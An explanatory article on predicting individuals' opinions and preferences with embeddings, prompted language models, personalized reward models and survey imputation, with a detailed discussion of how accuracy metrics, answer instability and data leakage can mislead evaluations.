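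To explain this, Blair and colleagues divide an embedding into a part that reflects stance and values and a part that reflects everything else, such as wording and style. If *a* is the participant's text, *p* the text they would prefer and *n* the other one, the difference between the two similarities is a sum:

$$\text{sim}(a,p) - \text{sim}(a,n) = \Delta_{\text{stance}} + \Delta_{\text{other}}$$

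The model ranks the texts correctly if the sum is positive. In the example, the sum is 0.82 − 0.87 = −0.05. The stance part might have contributed 0.10 in favor of the agreeing text, and the shared wording 0.15 in favor of the opposing one.

In ordinary discussions, people who share an opinion often phrase it similarly. Blair and colleagues sorted statements by how similar their embeddings were to the embedding of something the participant had written. Participants approved of the most similar fifth 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the least similar fifth. This difference could arise because the embeddings capture preferences or because they capture wording.

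They used 875 artificial cases to tell the two explanations apart. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each participant's text twice, once with the same stance in new words and once with the opposite stance in mostly the same words. An embedding model passed a case if it placed the version with the same stance closer to the original. Random guessing would pass half the time. The "before" columns below show how four embedding models did on these cases and on real ones in which participants had rated one statement above another.

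| Embedding model | Real cases, before | Real cases, after | Rewritten cases, before | Rewritten cases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

Before any further training, two of the four models chose the version with the opposite stance more than 90 percent of the time. All four did better than chance on the real cases. Much of their apparent ability to predict preferences therefore probably came from wording.

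The "after" columns show the results of training on more such rewrites. Blair and colleagues collected 2,000 political and social issues, had a language model write five opinions on each, and rewrote a sample of these in the same two ways. They then trained the embedding model to increase each opinion's similarity to the version that kept its stance, relative to the one that reversed it. They deliberately stopped early because, with enough training on these cases, a model would learn to treat shared wording as a sign of disagreement, which would be just as wrong.

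The best model improved by 32 points on the rewritten cases but by an average of only 3.4 points across 11 sets of real data. Its accuracy fell on some of those sets, from 69.2 to 61.9 percent in a discussion of universal basic income and from 69.7 to 65.9 percent in a survey about personalizing chatbots. The training removed a real flaw, but reversed sentences seem to account for only a small part of the difficulty of predicting what people will like.

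Votes on the topic itself improved accuracy more. Blair and colleagues left the original embedding model unchanged and learned a separate projection for each discussion from some participants' votes. They used it to predict other participants' preferences from texts those participants had written. Accuracy on the real cases rose to 77.6 percent, and about 50 comparisons from a discussion were enough to match the specially trained model. In the example about religion, the projection gave the agreeing text a similarity of 0.99 and the opposing one −0.74. The original embedding must therefore have contained the difference in stance, even though the ordinary similarity score didn't show it clearly.

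The projection scores a statement by its distance from the person's own text, so it can handle a statement such as "taxes should rise slightly", which people may reject because it goes too far or not far enough. The one-factor formula for agreement could not represent such statements. This advantage was hard to detect in practice, since a version that multiplied factors instead of measuring distance was about as accurate on the real cases (77.9 percent), though it did worse on the rewritten ones.

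A model that uses a person's own writing can also predict the answers of someone who hasn't voted at all. Vu, Abdurahman and colleagues had already tried this with personality and emotion questionnaires in *Predicting Responses to Psychological Questionnaires from Participants’ Social Media Posts* (2020). They represented each person by embeddings of their social media posts and each question by an embedding of its text, so their method could predict answers for new people and to new questions.

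### Putting a person's answers in the prompt

A large language model can also make the prediction without learned factors. Lequeu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. Their prompt listed the statements a participant had supported and opposed, added a new statement, and asked the model to return 1 if the participant would approve of it and 0 if not.

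Language models assign a probability to every token, a word or piece of text, that could come next. Researchers can read these probabilities directly instead of waiting for a written reply. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.54 and "0" a probability of 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. Counting only the two valid answers, the chance of approval is

$$\frac{0.54}{0.54 + 0.36} = 0.6$$

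Lequeu and colleagues simply took the more likely answer. For a survey question with five options, the same method gives five probabilities.

Prompting needs no votes from anyone else, so it works even for the first participant in a consultation. The model can also use details that would be hard to capture in a few factors. If someone supported a car ban "except for deliveries" and opposed a similar ban without the exception, a good model could recognize that deliveries matter to them. A prompt can include biographical details or interviews as well as votes. Researchers build digital twins by giving a language model a large amount of data about one real person.

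But the model's assumptions about which opinions go together come from its training text. In a particular town, opinions on a car ban might depend mainly on whether someone owns a shop, and one participant's votes wouldn't reveal this pattern. A researcher could add other people's answers to the prompt as examples. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts with 0, 10 and 100 examples against standard statistical methods for filling gaps in surveys.

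The 60 percent in the calculation above is the probability that the model produces a certain token, which depends partly on how the prompt presents the options. Of all the cases in which a model gives 60 percent, the participants might approve in 60 percent or in 80 percent, and we can find out only by comparing the model's predictions with real answers.

Prompting is also hard to scale, because the language model has to make a separate prediction for every combination of person and statement. Lequeu and colleagues put the number at 250 million for the largest consultation, which had 54,421 participants, so they tried prompting on only three of the smaller ones. Once STUMP has learned its factors, each prediction takes only a few multiplications.

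### Training the language model on people's answers

Training a language model on survey answers can replace some of the assumptions it picked up from text with patterns from real respondents. In the simplest version, researchers write out each person's survey as a sequence of questions and answers. The model predicts each answer from the ones before it, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual answer more probable. Matrix factorization learns its factors by the same principle. For a new person, the weights stay fixed and the person's answers go into the prompt.

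*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* uses a language model trained in a related way to draw conclusions about a new person or subject from a few observations. The model simulates answers that have not been given yet, and the spread of those answers measures the uncertainty of the prediction. If it simulates Dev's answer to the car question a hundred times and he supports the ban in 95 of the simulations, his known answers strongly predict that he supports it, whereas a count of 52 would mean that they barely help predict his answer.

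This kind of training may be particularly useful for correcting a model that overestimates how consistent people's views are, as it can after learning from political text. A model trained on a representative survey should learn how often supporters of redistribution oppose higher taxes, as Femi does. But the patterns it learns will come from the people and years in its training data, and may not hold for others.

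In the approach described so far, everyone shares the same weights. People give far too few answers to train a separate version of the model for each person. Blair and colleagues trained their embedding model with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a compact set of corrections. At the setting they used, the corrections to a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 17 million weights, would still include 131,072 numbers. If a person has answered 20 questions, an enormous number of different corrections would reproduce those answers perfectly but could give different predictions for the twenty-first.

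A compromise is to share most of the model across people and learn only a short list of numbers for each person, as Kim and Lee did with their survey respondents. The shared part learns from everybody's answers, so each person's own answers only have to determine those few numbers.

### Predicting which AI replies a person would prefer

Developers of AI systems use the same compromise to personalize reward models, which learn to predict people's judgments of an AI system's outputs. Reward models typically learn from comparisons in which people choose the better of two replies. They give each reply a score, and developers train the AI system to produce replies that score highly. Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons. If 60 percent of people prefer short replies, the pooled model learns to favor short replies slightly for everyone, including the 40 percent who like detail.

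An earlier approach to this kind of disagreement came from systems that detect toxic comments. People who label comments often disagree about what counts as toxic, and an ordinary classifier tends to learn the majority's view. In 2022, Gordon and colleagues proposed "jury learning", in which a model predicts how each labeler would judge a comment. A developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for example by requiring more members of groups that often face harassment. The system then selects labelers who fit that description and combines their predicted judgments. The developer therefore has to choose openly whose opinions count, instead of leaving that to whoever labeled the data.

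Personalized reward models predict what each user would choose, usually without combining the results into one verdict. *LoRe* (2025) adapts collaborative filtering to comparisons. It learns a small set of basic scores that all users share, and gives each user a list of weights that determines how much each basic score counts. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) gives the resulting score for user *u*, request *x* and reply *y* as

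$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V w_u$$

The embedding *e* represents the reply, *V* converts it into the basic scores, and *w* holds the user's weights. The model predicts the user's choice between two replies by subtracting one reply's score from the other's and applying the logistic function to the difference.

Suppose there are two basic scores, which happen to correspond to brevity and warmth. Reply A scores 1.0 higher than reply B on brevity and 0.5 lower on warmth. For a user with weights (0.8, 0.4), the weighted difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the model predicts a 65 percent chance that they choose A. For a user with weights (0.2, 1.6), the difference is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and the chance is 35 percent.

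This formula is almost the same as STUMP's. The table *V* replaces STUMP's projection, the user's weights replace the person's factors, and the difference between two replies replaces the embedding of a single statement. Both models can therefore make predictions about text that nobody has evaluated.

For a new user, LoRe keeps the basic scores fixed and learns only the user's weights, using a few comparisons. How many it needs depends partly on which replies the user compares. If the replies differ only in length, the user's choices reveal nothing about their preference for warmth, however many they make. If a model has ten weights per user, fewer than ten comparisons must leave at least one combination of weights untested. Even ten may not be enough, because people don't always choose the reply with the higher score. The first user in the example would choose the lower-scoring one 35 percent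 of the time.

Choosing comparisons carefully can save effort. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a procedure that works in rounds. Each round selects a pair of replies based on how uncertain the estimates for a user still are, records which reply the user prefers, and estimates the user's weights again. A penalty like the one in matrix factorization keeps the first few choices from producing extreme weights. *PerSPL* (2026) instead adds a shared pool of unlabeled replies, aiming to improve predictions for existing and new users without asking them for more feedback.

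Comparing two replies doesn't reveal whether a user likes both or finds both unacceptable, which a vote on each reply would. A reward model trained on comparisons predicts the user's choice from the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 points to both doesn't change the prediction. Such a model could therefore rank policy proposals perfectly and still not predict which ones a person would support.

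Predicting a user's preferences may also be possible without labeled comparisons from that user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares several personalized reward models with a ranking method that uses only material such as a user's past reviews. Each method had to pick the best of 64 candidate texts. The ranking method did about as well as the strongest factorized reward model and only slightly worse than the best model overall, both of which needed labeled comparisons from each user. However, the study scored the chosen texts by how closely their wording overlapped with a reference text, which only indirectly measures what the users would have preferred.

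## How can one tell whether a prediction is accurate?

The same predictions can look good or useless depending on how researchers score them. Suppose eight people vote for a proposal and two vote against it. A model estimates the chance of a yes vote as 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 for the eight supporters, and as 0.65 and 0.3 for the two opponents. If it predicts a yes whenever the chance is above 0.5, it gets seven supporters and one opponent right. The table compares the model with a rule that gives everyone a chance of 0.8 and therefore always predicts yes.

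| Measure | Model | Same guess for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 80% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.16 |

Balanced accuracy can distinguish the two, unlike the share correct, because it averages the model's success rates with supporters (7 out of 8) and with opponents (1 out of 2). AUC is the share of supporter-opponent pairs in which the model gives the supporter the higher chance of support, which here is 14 out of 16.

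AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If the model halved every predicted chance, its AUC would stay at 0.875, although it would now predict that everyone votes no. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), would get worse. For a prediction of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if the person votes yes and 0.81 if they vote no. The model's actual Brier score is 18 percent lower than the constant guess's, an improvement that statisticians call the Brier skill score.

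### High scores without any knowledge of the person

When people answer on a scale, counting exact matches treats a near miss as a complete failure. Many researchers use distance-based accuracy instead:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average error}}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

If someone chooses 60 on a slider from 0 to 100 and the model predicts 70, the prediction scores 0.9. But if people's answers are spread evenly along the slider, someone who always guesses 50 will be off by 25 on average and score 0.75. If most answers lie near the middle, the same guess scores higher.

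Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had 1,052 American adults complete a two-hour interview, several surveys and five economic games with real money at stake. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the latest version of the study) then used the interview and survey answers to imitate each person in the games. Its distance-based accuracy was 0.71, slightly below the 0.72 achieved by predicting the average choice for everyone. Random guessing scored 0.61, and the participants themselves scored 0.79 when they played again two weeks later.

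AUC has a similar weakness if researchers pool the answers to different questions. If 90 percent of people agree with one statement and 10 percent with another, a model that uses only these two figures will have a pooled AUC of 0.9, because most of the yes answers come from the popular statement and most of the no answers from the unpopular one. Within each statement, its AUC is 0.5. This is how Kim and Lee's model could still do well when given the wrong respondents' profiles.

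An accuracy figure therefore means little without the scores of simpler methods on the same answers. Park and colleagues report several for 150 questions from the General Social Survey:

| Method | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Language model with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants' answers | 72.6% |
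| Language model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

To show any knowledge of individuals, a model has to beat a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. The model with demographics barely did so, even though its prompt described each person's ideology, race, gender and age. It had not seen the other participants' answers, so matching this baseline suggests that it had learned something about Americans in general. A demographic baseline shows whether a person's own answers add anything to knowing which groups they belong to, and here they added about 12 points.

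A language model should also be compared with a method that learns only from patterns in the answers. Matrix factorization is the obvious choice, and it nearly matched Kim and Lee's best model on skipped answers. Park and colleagues used decision trees for a similar purpose, and the trees almost exactly matched the language model. But unlike the language model, the trees had learned from other people's answers to the same questions.

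### Correlation across questions and across people

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It is 1 if they do so perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Researchers who have many people's answers to many questions can calculate it in two ways, which can give opposite impressions of a prediction's accuracy.

In this invented example, four people rate three proposals from 0 to 10. Each cell shows the person's rating, with the model's prediction in brackets.

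| Person | Schools should teach first aid | Voting should be compulsory | Shops should close on Saturdays | Correlation across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karim | 9 (9) | 6 (6) | 1 (3) | 0.99 |
| Lena | 9 (7) | 4 (4) | 3 (3) | 1.00 |
| Marco | 7 (9) | 6 (4) | 3 (1) | 0.91 |
| Nora | 7 (7) | 4 (6) | 1 (1) | 0.93 |
| **Correlation across people** | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

All four people like first aid lessons and dislike closing shops. The predictions follow the same order, so the correlation for each person is high. But the predictions don't identify who likes a proposal more than others do. Karim and Lena both gave first aid a 9, and the model predicted 9 and 7. Marco and Nora both gave it a 7, and the model again predicted 9 and 7. The distance-based accuracy of the whole table is 0.90, the same as if the model had predicted each proposal's average rating for everybody.

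Something similar probably happened when Park and colleagues predicted personality. They calculated a correlation for each participant across five traits and averaged the results. With demographics alone, the correlation was 0.73, but the average error was 0.65 points on a scale from 1 to 5, no better than predicting the sample's average for everyone. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model can put the traits in roughly the right order with little information about the person. Adding interviews and surveys raised the correlation to 0.86 and, more importantly, cut the error to 0.47.

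The relevant correlation depends on what the prediction is for. A system that picks one of several proposals for Karim has to rank them as he would, so the correlation across questions is relevant, provided the researchers compare it with the correlation that a ranking by popularity achieves. The correlation across people is relevant for a system that looks for people who would object to a proposal. Researchers can remove the advantage that comes from popularity by subtracting each question's average from both the answers and the predictions before they calculate either correlation.

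Neither correlation shows how close the predictions are to the real results. If a model overestimated every result by exactly 20 percentage points, the correlation would still be perfect. Kim and Lee used their individual predictions to estimate what share of the public would agree with questions that had no answers in the model's training data. The estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with the real shares, but only 17.5 percent of the estimates were within five percentage points of the real share.

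### When people change their own answers

Some prediction errors occur because people answer the same question differently when asked again. Many researchers therefore report test-retest consistency, the share of answers that people repeat. Normalized accuracy is the model's accuracy divided by this share. For the language model with interviews and surveys, it is 72.8/79.5, or 92 percent.

Dividing by participants' own consistency also inflates the score of a model that has no information about the person. In this study, always choosing the most common answer has a normalized accuracy of 75 percent. If 80 percent of people say yes to a question and people repeat their answers 85 percent of the time, always predicting yes has a normalized accuracy of 94 percent. Park and colleagues planned from the start to use normalized accuracy, but the main text of the latest version of their paper gives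 the raw figures next to participants' consistency.

A more informative calculation asks how much of the distance between the baseline and people's own consistency the model has covered:

$$\frac{\text{model} - \text{commonest answer}}{\text{retest} - \text{commonest answer}} = \frac{72.8 - 59.3}{79.5 - 59.3} \approx 67\%$$

The model with demographics covers about 5 percent of the distance, and always predicting the most common answer covers none. This measure is unstable when the two reference points are close together. For example, with a baseline of 80 percent and a consistency of 85 percent, each additional percentage point of accuracy raises the result by 20 points.

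A model's accuracy can also exceed a person's consistency. Suppose someone would say yes 90 percent of the time if we could ask them the same question repeatedly without their remembering it. Two of their answers would match 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that always predicts yes for this person would be right 90 percent of the time, and dividing 90 by 82 gives a normalized accuracy of about 110 percent. The model scores higher because its prediction stays the same, while both answers in the retest vary at random.

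This example assumes that the person has a stable leaning, which political scientists have disputed since the 1960s. Converse argued that many people have no real opinion even on major issues, and that their answers change because the answers are more or less arbitrary. If he was right, those people have no real opinion on those issues for a model to predict. In 1975 Christopher Achen used statistical models to argue that most of the change came from imprecise survey questions, and that the underlying opinions were fairly stable. In that case a model could predict someone's real position better than their changing answers suggest.

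*Measuring Issue Preferences* points out that earlier analyses relied on surveys that interviewed the same people three times, which gave too little information to test how well either explanation fitted the data. Researchers also compared well-informed people with others, expecting both groups to give similarly stable answers if the questions were at fault, but the results were mixed.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that people answer questions from conflicting considerations rather than a fixed preference, and that their answer depends on which considerations are on their mind at the time. Someone might oppose a tax after thinking about their rent and support it after thinking about the local hospital.

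In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) argue that a large part of the instability in survey answers comes from randomness inherent in human decisions, and that neither missing opinions nor bad questions can explain most of it. They typically asked the same two-option question twice within one survey, with a few other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 percent of people changed their answer, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. In four experiments, improving the wording made no significant difference.

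Most of their questions asked people to choose between two invented options that differed in several ways. Such choices may often be close, so the 23 percent figure might not apply to a simple question about compulsory voting. However, they report similar results for many other kinds of question, and their estimate for voting choices in a 1948 study was between 11 and 33 percent. Their explanation has much the same consequence as Achen's for someone building a predictive model, because both imply that answers reflect a stable leaning, which a model could predict, plus some variation that nobody can predict.

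People also change their answers about moral choices with serious consequences. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants saw six pairs of patients repeatedly, with the details in a different order. In the larger experiment, people made their usual choice at least 99 percent of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient. For the three controversial pairs, this fell to between 86 and 88 percent. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed a choice.

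These figures are not comparable with ordinary retest results. Someone who makes their usual choice 86 percent of the time will give the same answer on two random occasions only about 76 percent of the time, which is close to what Jenke and King found.

The instability doesn't seem to come from carelessness, since people took longer over the choices that departed from their usual one. They also changed their minds more often about patients who, judging by their other choices, seemed to have similar priority for them. The samples were small (19 people in one experiment and 52 in the other, after many had dropped out), so the exact rates are uncertain, but it makes sense that close decisions are the least stable.

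Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80 percent of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73 percent for models of different people. Part of the disagreement came from the small amount of training data, since models of an artificial participant who applied the same rules every time agreed on only 89 percent. Even so, a system trained on one session's answers could favor different patients than one trained on the same person's answers a few days later.

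### When the answer is already in the data

A test also overstates accuracy if the model has, in effect, already been given the answer, a problem researchers call leakage. The most obvious kind comes from questions that ask almost the same thing. In Park and colleagues' study, both the interview and the survey asked whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while the participant was growing up, so a model with the interview transcript could copy the answer. The researchers used a language model and then human reviewers to check 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions for such duplicates, and removed 27 survey questions from the test.

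Removing duplicate questions still leaves related ones. For example, a model could predict someone's view of sex before marriage from their answer about sex between young teenagers. The test is still fair if a company will have the same related answers when it uses the system. But if the company claims that the system can predict opinions on new topics, the test should hide whole topics from the model.

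Kim and Lee tested a model on questions that lacked answers for some years. When they removed entire groups of related questions, the share of their population estimates within five points of the truth fell only from 73.6 to 72.8 percent. This suggests that the model was using broad patterns of opinion, at least for questions that people had answered in other years.

Leakage can also come from the text used to train a language model. The General Social Survey has published results for decades, so a model might reproduce a percentage from a report instead of inferring it. To test for this, Kim and Lee checked their predictions for 2021. Their models' training text ended by September 2021, so it probably didn't include that year's answers. The predictions were no less accurate for 2021 than for other years. Newer models would need another check, because their training text includes later reports.

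Park and colleagues collected new answers in 2024 and have not released the interviews publicly, so the model is unlikely to have memorized what any participant said. It could still have learned from published surveys which answers are popular. Comparing it with always guessing the most common answer is therefore useful here too. The model did 13.5 points better, which knowledge of popularity alone can't explain.

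### Checks that need few or no human answers

All of these measures require real answers, which are expensive to collect. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose cheaper checks for deciding whether a simulation is worth testing further. They asked nine language models to rate, on a six-point scale, how much various claims could harm particular groups. The models answered as a man, a woman and an average person.

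Their check of logical consistency uses the fact that the average of a population made up of men and women must lie between the men's average and the women's. If the simulated men give a claim a 2 and the women give it a 4, a population average of 5 is impossible. A stricter version requires the same mix of men and women to explain every claim on a topic:

$$\mu_{\text{average}} = q\,\mu_{\text{men}} + (1-q)\,\mu_{\text{women}}$$

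Suppose the men again give two claims a 2 and the women give both a 4. If the average person gives one claim a 3, then *q*, the share of men, must be 50 percent. If the average person gives the other claim a 2.2, *q* must be 90 percent. Each average is possible on its own, but the same population can't have both.

Few simulations passed when Neumann and colleagues tried 96 combinations of model, prompt and divisive topic, such as abortion. The model met the looser requirement for at least 80 percent of the claims in only 12 combinations, and a fixed mix could explain the results in only 19. Anyone who used the answers as population averages would be misled, even if a model asked to answer as an average person is describing a typical individual, whose opinion need not equal the population's mean.

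The other check compares the simulation with what people who know the subject expect. Men and women should hardly differ on whether "a circle is round" is a harmful claim, but should differ on claims about abortion. No model met both expectations. Seven of the nine showed a statistically significant difference between men and women on the harmless claims, though some of these differences were tiny, such as 0.11 points for GPT-5-mini, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5-mini also showed no significant difference on abortion, which is probably the more serious failure because it misses a real disagreement.

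Training one of the older models on human ratings of just 40 claims made it match expectations on every topic tested, but its pass rate on the looser consistency check fell from 44 to 19 percent. An earlier version, *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025), also checked whether results stayed stable when the prompt changed, and again found the models unreliable. Checks like these can rule out a bad simulation with little effort, but they test only group-level results. A model could pass all of them by getting the averages for men and women right while assigning individual opinions at random within each group.

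## How well can survey answers be predicted from other survey answers?

How well a survey answer can be predicted depends mostly on whether other people have answered the same question. Kim and Lee's study of the General Social Survey shows this by testing one model on skipped answers, missing years and unasked questions.

The model represents each question, person and year as a list of 50 numbers. Alpaca-7B, an open language model from 2023, converts the text of a question into 4,096 numbers, and a projection reduces these to 50. Training adjusts the projection and the lists for people and years, but leaves the language model unchanged. The model also learns from each respondent's party and political ideology. Adding age, race, income and similar details made little difference, so Kim and Lee left them out.

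To make a prediction, the model joins the three lists into one, *x*₀, and passes it through three "cross layers", which multiply its numbers together:

$$x_{l+1} = x_0 \odot (W_l x_l + b_l) + x_l$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number, and training sets the weights *W* and *b*. Suppose the joined list has only two numbers, 0.5 for how much the question concerns religion and 0.8 for how religious the person is. With suitable weights, the first layer multiplies them and adds the product, 0.4, to the first number. If the question had nothing to do with religion, the product would be zero, and the person's religiosity would add nothing. The next layer can multiply the product by a number for the year, so that religion matters more for a question in one decade than in another. (The model's real numbers have no such labels.)

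Matrix factorization only multiplies a person's factors by an item's. Cross layers can also multiply two numbers that describe the same person, so the model can learn, for example, that ideology affects educated people's opinions more than other people's. Three ordinary layers then turn the result into a probability of agreement. A training run costs about $7 in rented computing time.

Kim and Lee tried two other language models in place of Alpaca. They also compared their approach with matrix factorization and MICE, a standard statistical method that estimates each missing answer from the person's other answers and repeats this until the estimates stabilize. The table gives the AUC for each.

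| Method | Skipped answers | Missing years | Unasked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model with Alpaca-7B | 0.868 | 0.862 | 0.701 |
| Full model with GPT-J-6B | 0.866 | 0.861 | 0.661 |
| Full model with RoBERTa-large | 0.860 | 0.854 | 0.573 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.856 | 0.807 | Not possible |
| MICE | 0.780 | 0.727 | Not possible |

The choice of language model hardly matters when other people have answered the question. RoBERTa-large, the smallest of the three, scores only 0.008 lower than Alpaca when predicting answers that some people skipped. On questions no one was asked, RoBERTa-large is barely better than guessing, because the model has to infer from the wording alone how the question relates to other questions.

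A language model adds very little to conventional methods for predicting skipped answers. Matrix factorization predicted 78.4 percent of them correctly, against 78.3 percent for the language model, and Kim and Lee consider conventional methods adequate for a fairly complete survey with scattered gaps. The number of questions matters more. When they trained the language model on only 50 questions, using respondents from 2016 to 2021, the AUC was 0.83, and it peaked at 0.88 with about 200 questions. They suggest that a pollster could cover twice as many topics by asking each participant half of the questions and predicting the other answers with such a model.

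These scores come from answers hidden at random. Kim and Lee also simulated gaps that were not random. They hid the answers of people whose demographic details made them likely to skip a question, and kept those details from the model. The AUC fell to 0.824 for their model and 0.794 for matrix factorization. But in this simulation people's answers were linked to the gaps only indirectly, through characteristics such as age and income. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the models would do when people skip a question because of what they would have answered, as listeners did when they rated mainly the songs they liked.

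### Years when the survey left a question out

The language model seems to help more with missing years, but Kim and Lee report two different sizes for its lead over matrix factorization. In the main comparison, the AUC was 0.862 for the full model and 0.807 for matrix factorization. In a later comparison with other forms of matrix factorization, the scores were 0.829 and 0.728, so the lead was nearly twice as large. They don't explain the difference.

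The likely reason is that the two comparisons cover different questions. The main result appears to be based on about 12.0 million hidden answers. In another experiment, where the model again scored 0.829, one tenth of the data contained 1.43 million answers, which suggests a total of about 14.3 million. The extra 2.3 million answers probably belong to the roughly 2,200 questions that the survey asked in only one year. About a thousand answers to each would account for the difference.

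If a question was asked in only one year, hiding that year removes every answer to it, so it becomes an unasked question and matrix factorization can learn nothing about it. If this explanation is right, 0.862 against 0.807 is the fairer comparison for a historian who wants to fill a gap in a series, because the wider lead partly reflects questions that matrix factorization could not handle.

Predictions didn't get much worse for more distant years. For years before a question's first appearance in the training data, the AUC was 0.855 when the nearest known year was one year away and 0.835 when it was eight or more years away. The patterns that connect Americans' opinions must have been fairly stable, at least for the questions that stayed in the survey.

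The model did worse than guessing on some questions. Its AUC for whether people approve of how the president is doing his job was 0.443, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Approval depends on the president's party, so a pattern from one presidency may reverse in the next. The AUC was 0.388 for "I consider myself pro-life" but 0.797 for "I consider myself pro-choice." The wording is nearly identical, so the model may have treated the two statements as expressing similar views.

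The strength of the relationship between a question's answers and ideology explained only about 5 percent of the variation in AUC between questions, so a political question isn't necessarily easy to predict. The model accurately predicted answers to some questions about private prayer and traditional gender roles, although they had little connection with ideology. It did poorly on trust in the news media, which divides liberals from conservatives.

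Historians usually care more about the share of the public that held a view than about individual respondents. Kim and Lee compared their model's estimates of that share with those from simple trend lines drawn through a question's results in other years. Across all questions, the best kind of line was off by an average of 3.3 percentage points, slightly less than the model's 3.8. The model was more accurate when results were known for only two years, with an average error of 4.7 points compared with the line's 5.5. With only one known year, a trend line can't be drawn, and the model was off by 5.1 points on average.

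Kim and Lee also checked the model against polls by other organizations, including polls from years when the General Social Survey hadn't asked the question. The predictions differed from these polls by an average of 12.0 points. The General Social Survey's own results differed from other polls taken in the same year by almost as much, 11.2 points, so Kim and Lee conclude that the model comes close to the best possible score.

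The comparison can't show that the model is accurate to within a few points, though, because the real surveys disagree so much. Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers matched the questions. They had a language model judge whether a "yes" to one question would generally imply a "yes" to the other, which can be true even when the questions differ in important ways. For example, someone who supports same-sex marriage would presumably also support civil unions, but civil unions might have more supporters overall.

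The individual examples are more persuasive. The model's estimates of support for same-sex marriage closely followed polls from 1992 on, most of which were taken in years when the General Social Survey had no matching question. No polls can confirm its estimates for the 1970s and 1980s. After 1996, the survey stopped asking about busing Black and white children to schools in other districts. The model's estimate for 2019 was close to a Gallup poll that year, although a single poll is limited evidence.

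### Questions that nobody has answered

For unasked questions, 17.5 percent of the model's population estimates fall within five percentage points of the real result, and 34.3 percent fall within ten. If the real results were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, someone who always guessed 50 percent would be within five points 10 percent of the time and within ten points 20 percent of the time. The model does better than that, but most of its estimates are off by more than ten points and would mislead anyone who treated them as poll results.

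Small changes in wording may be part of the problem. The General Social Survey has used two similar statements about same-sex marriage, one saying that homosexual couples "have the right" to marry and the other that they "should have the right". Kim and Lee had the model predict every respondent's answer to both. Predicted agreement averaged 37.4 percent for the first and 27.9 percent for the second. People may well respond differently to the two statements, but the survey never asked both in the same year, so nobody knows whether the real difference is close to 9.5 points.

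A stronger language model might do better without any special training. Kim and Lee tested this by describing people who took the 2018 survey to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash and asking the models to predict each person's answers. Some prompts also included ten of the person's answers to other questions.

| Method | Share correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographics and ten random answers | 64.4% |
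| GPT-4o, demographics and ten answers to the most related questions | 70.3% |
| Kim and Lee's model, unasked questions | 67.2% |

The third result, an apparent win for GPT-4o, relied on people's existing answers to the target question. The researchers used them to find the ten most related questions, those whose answers correlated most strongly with answers to the target question, so the result doesn't test prediction on unasked questions. In the two prompts that didn't use this information, GPT-4o was about three points behind the trained model and Gemini was about two points behind. Newer models have since overtaken both language models, so the comparison may understate what prompting can do today.

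Ten random answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy by less than a point, and ten closely related ones raised it by more than six. For a new question, a researcher could choose related questions by reading them, without knowing any answers. Kim and Lee didn't test this method, which would be hard to use for a subject unlike anything in the survey. They say their results may not hold for some topics, such as attitudes towards K-pop. They think predictions for unasked questions could help researchers decide what to include in a survey, but should not directly inform decisions that could harm individuals.

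### From one topic to another

Predicting answers across different topics is difficult partly because you can't see from the wording which questions are usefully connected. A question about whether humans developed from animals shares almost no words with one about same-sex marriage, yet their answers were among the more strongly correlated in the General Social Survey.

To test whether their model depends on obviously related questions, Kim and Lee removed the 50 questions most closely correlated with support for same-sex marriage, including questions about sex, abortion, marijuana and religion. The model's AUC for same-sex marriage fell only slightly, so many weakly related answers can replace a few strongly related ones. However, the model still had answers to the same-sex marriage question from other years, which it could use to learn how that topic relates to the others.

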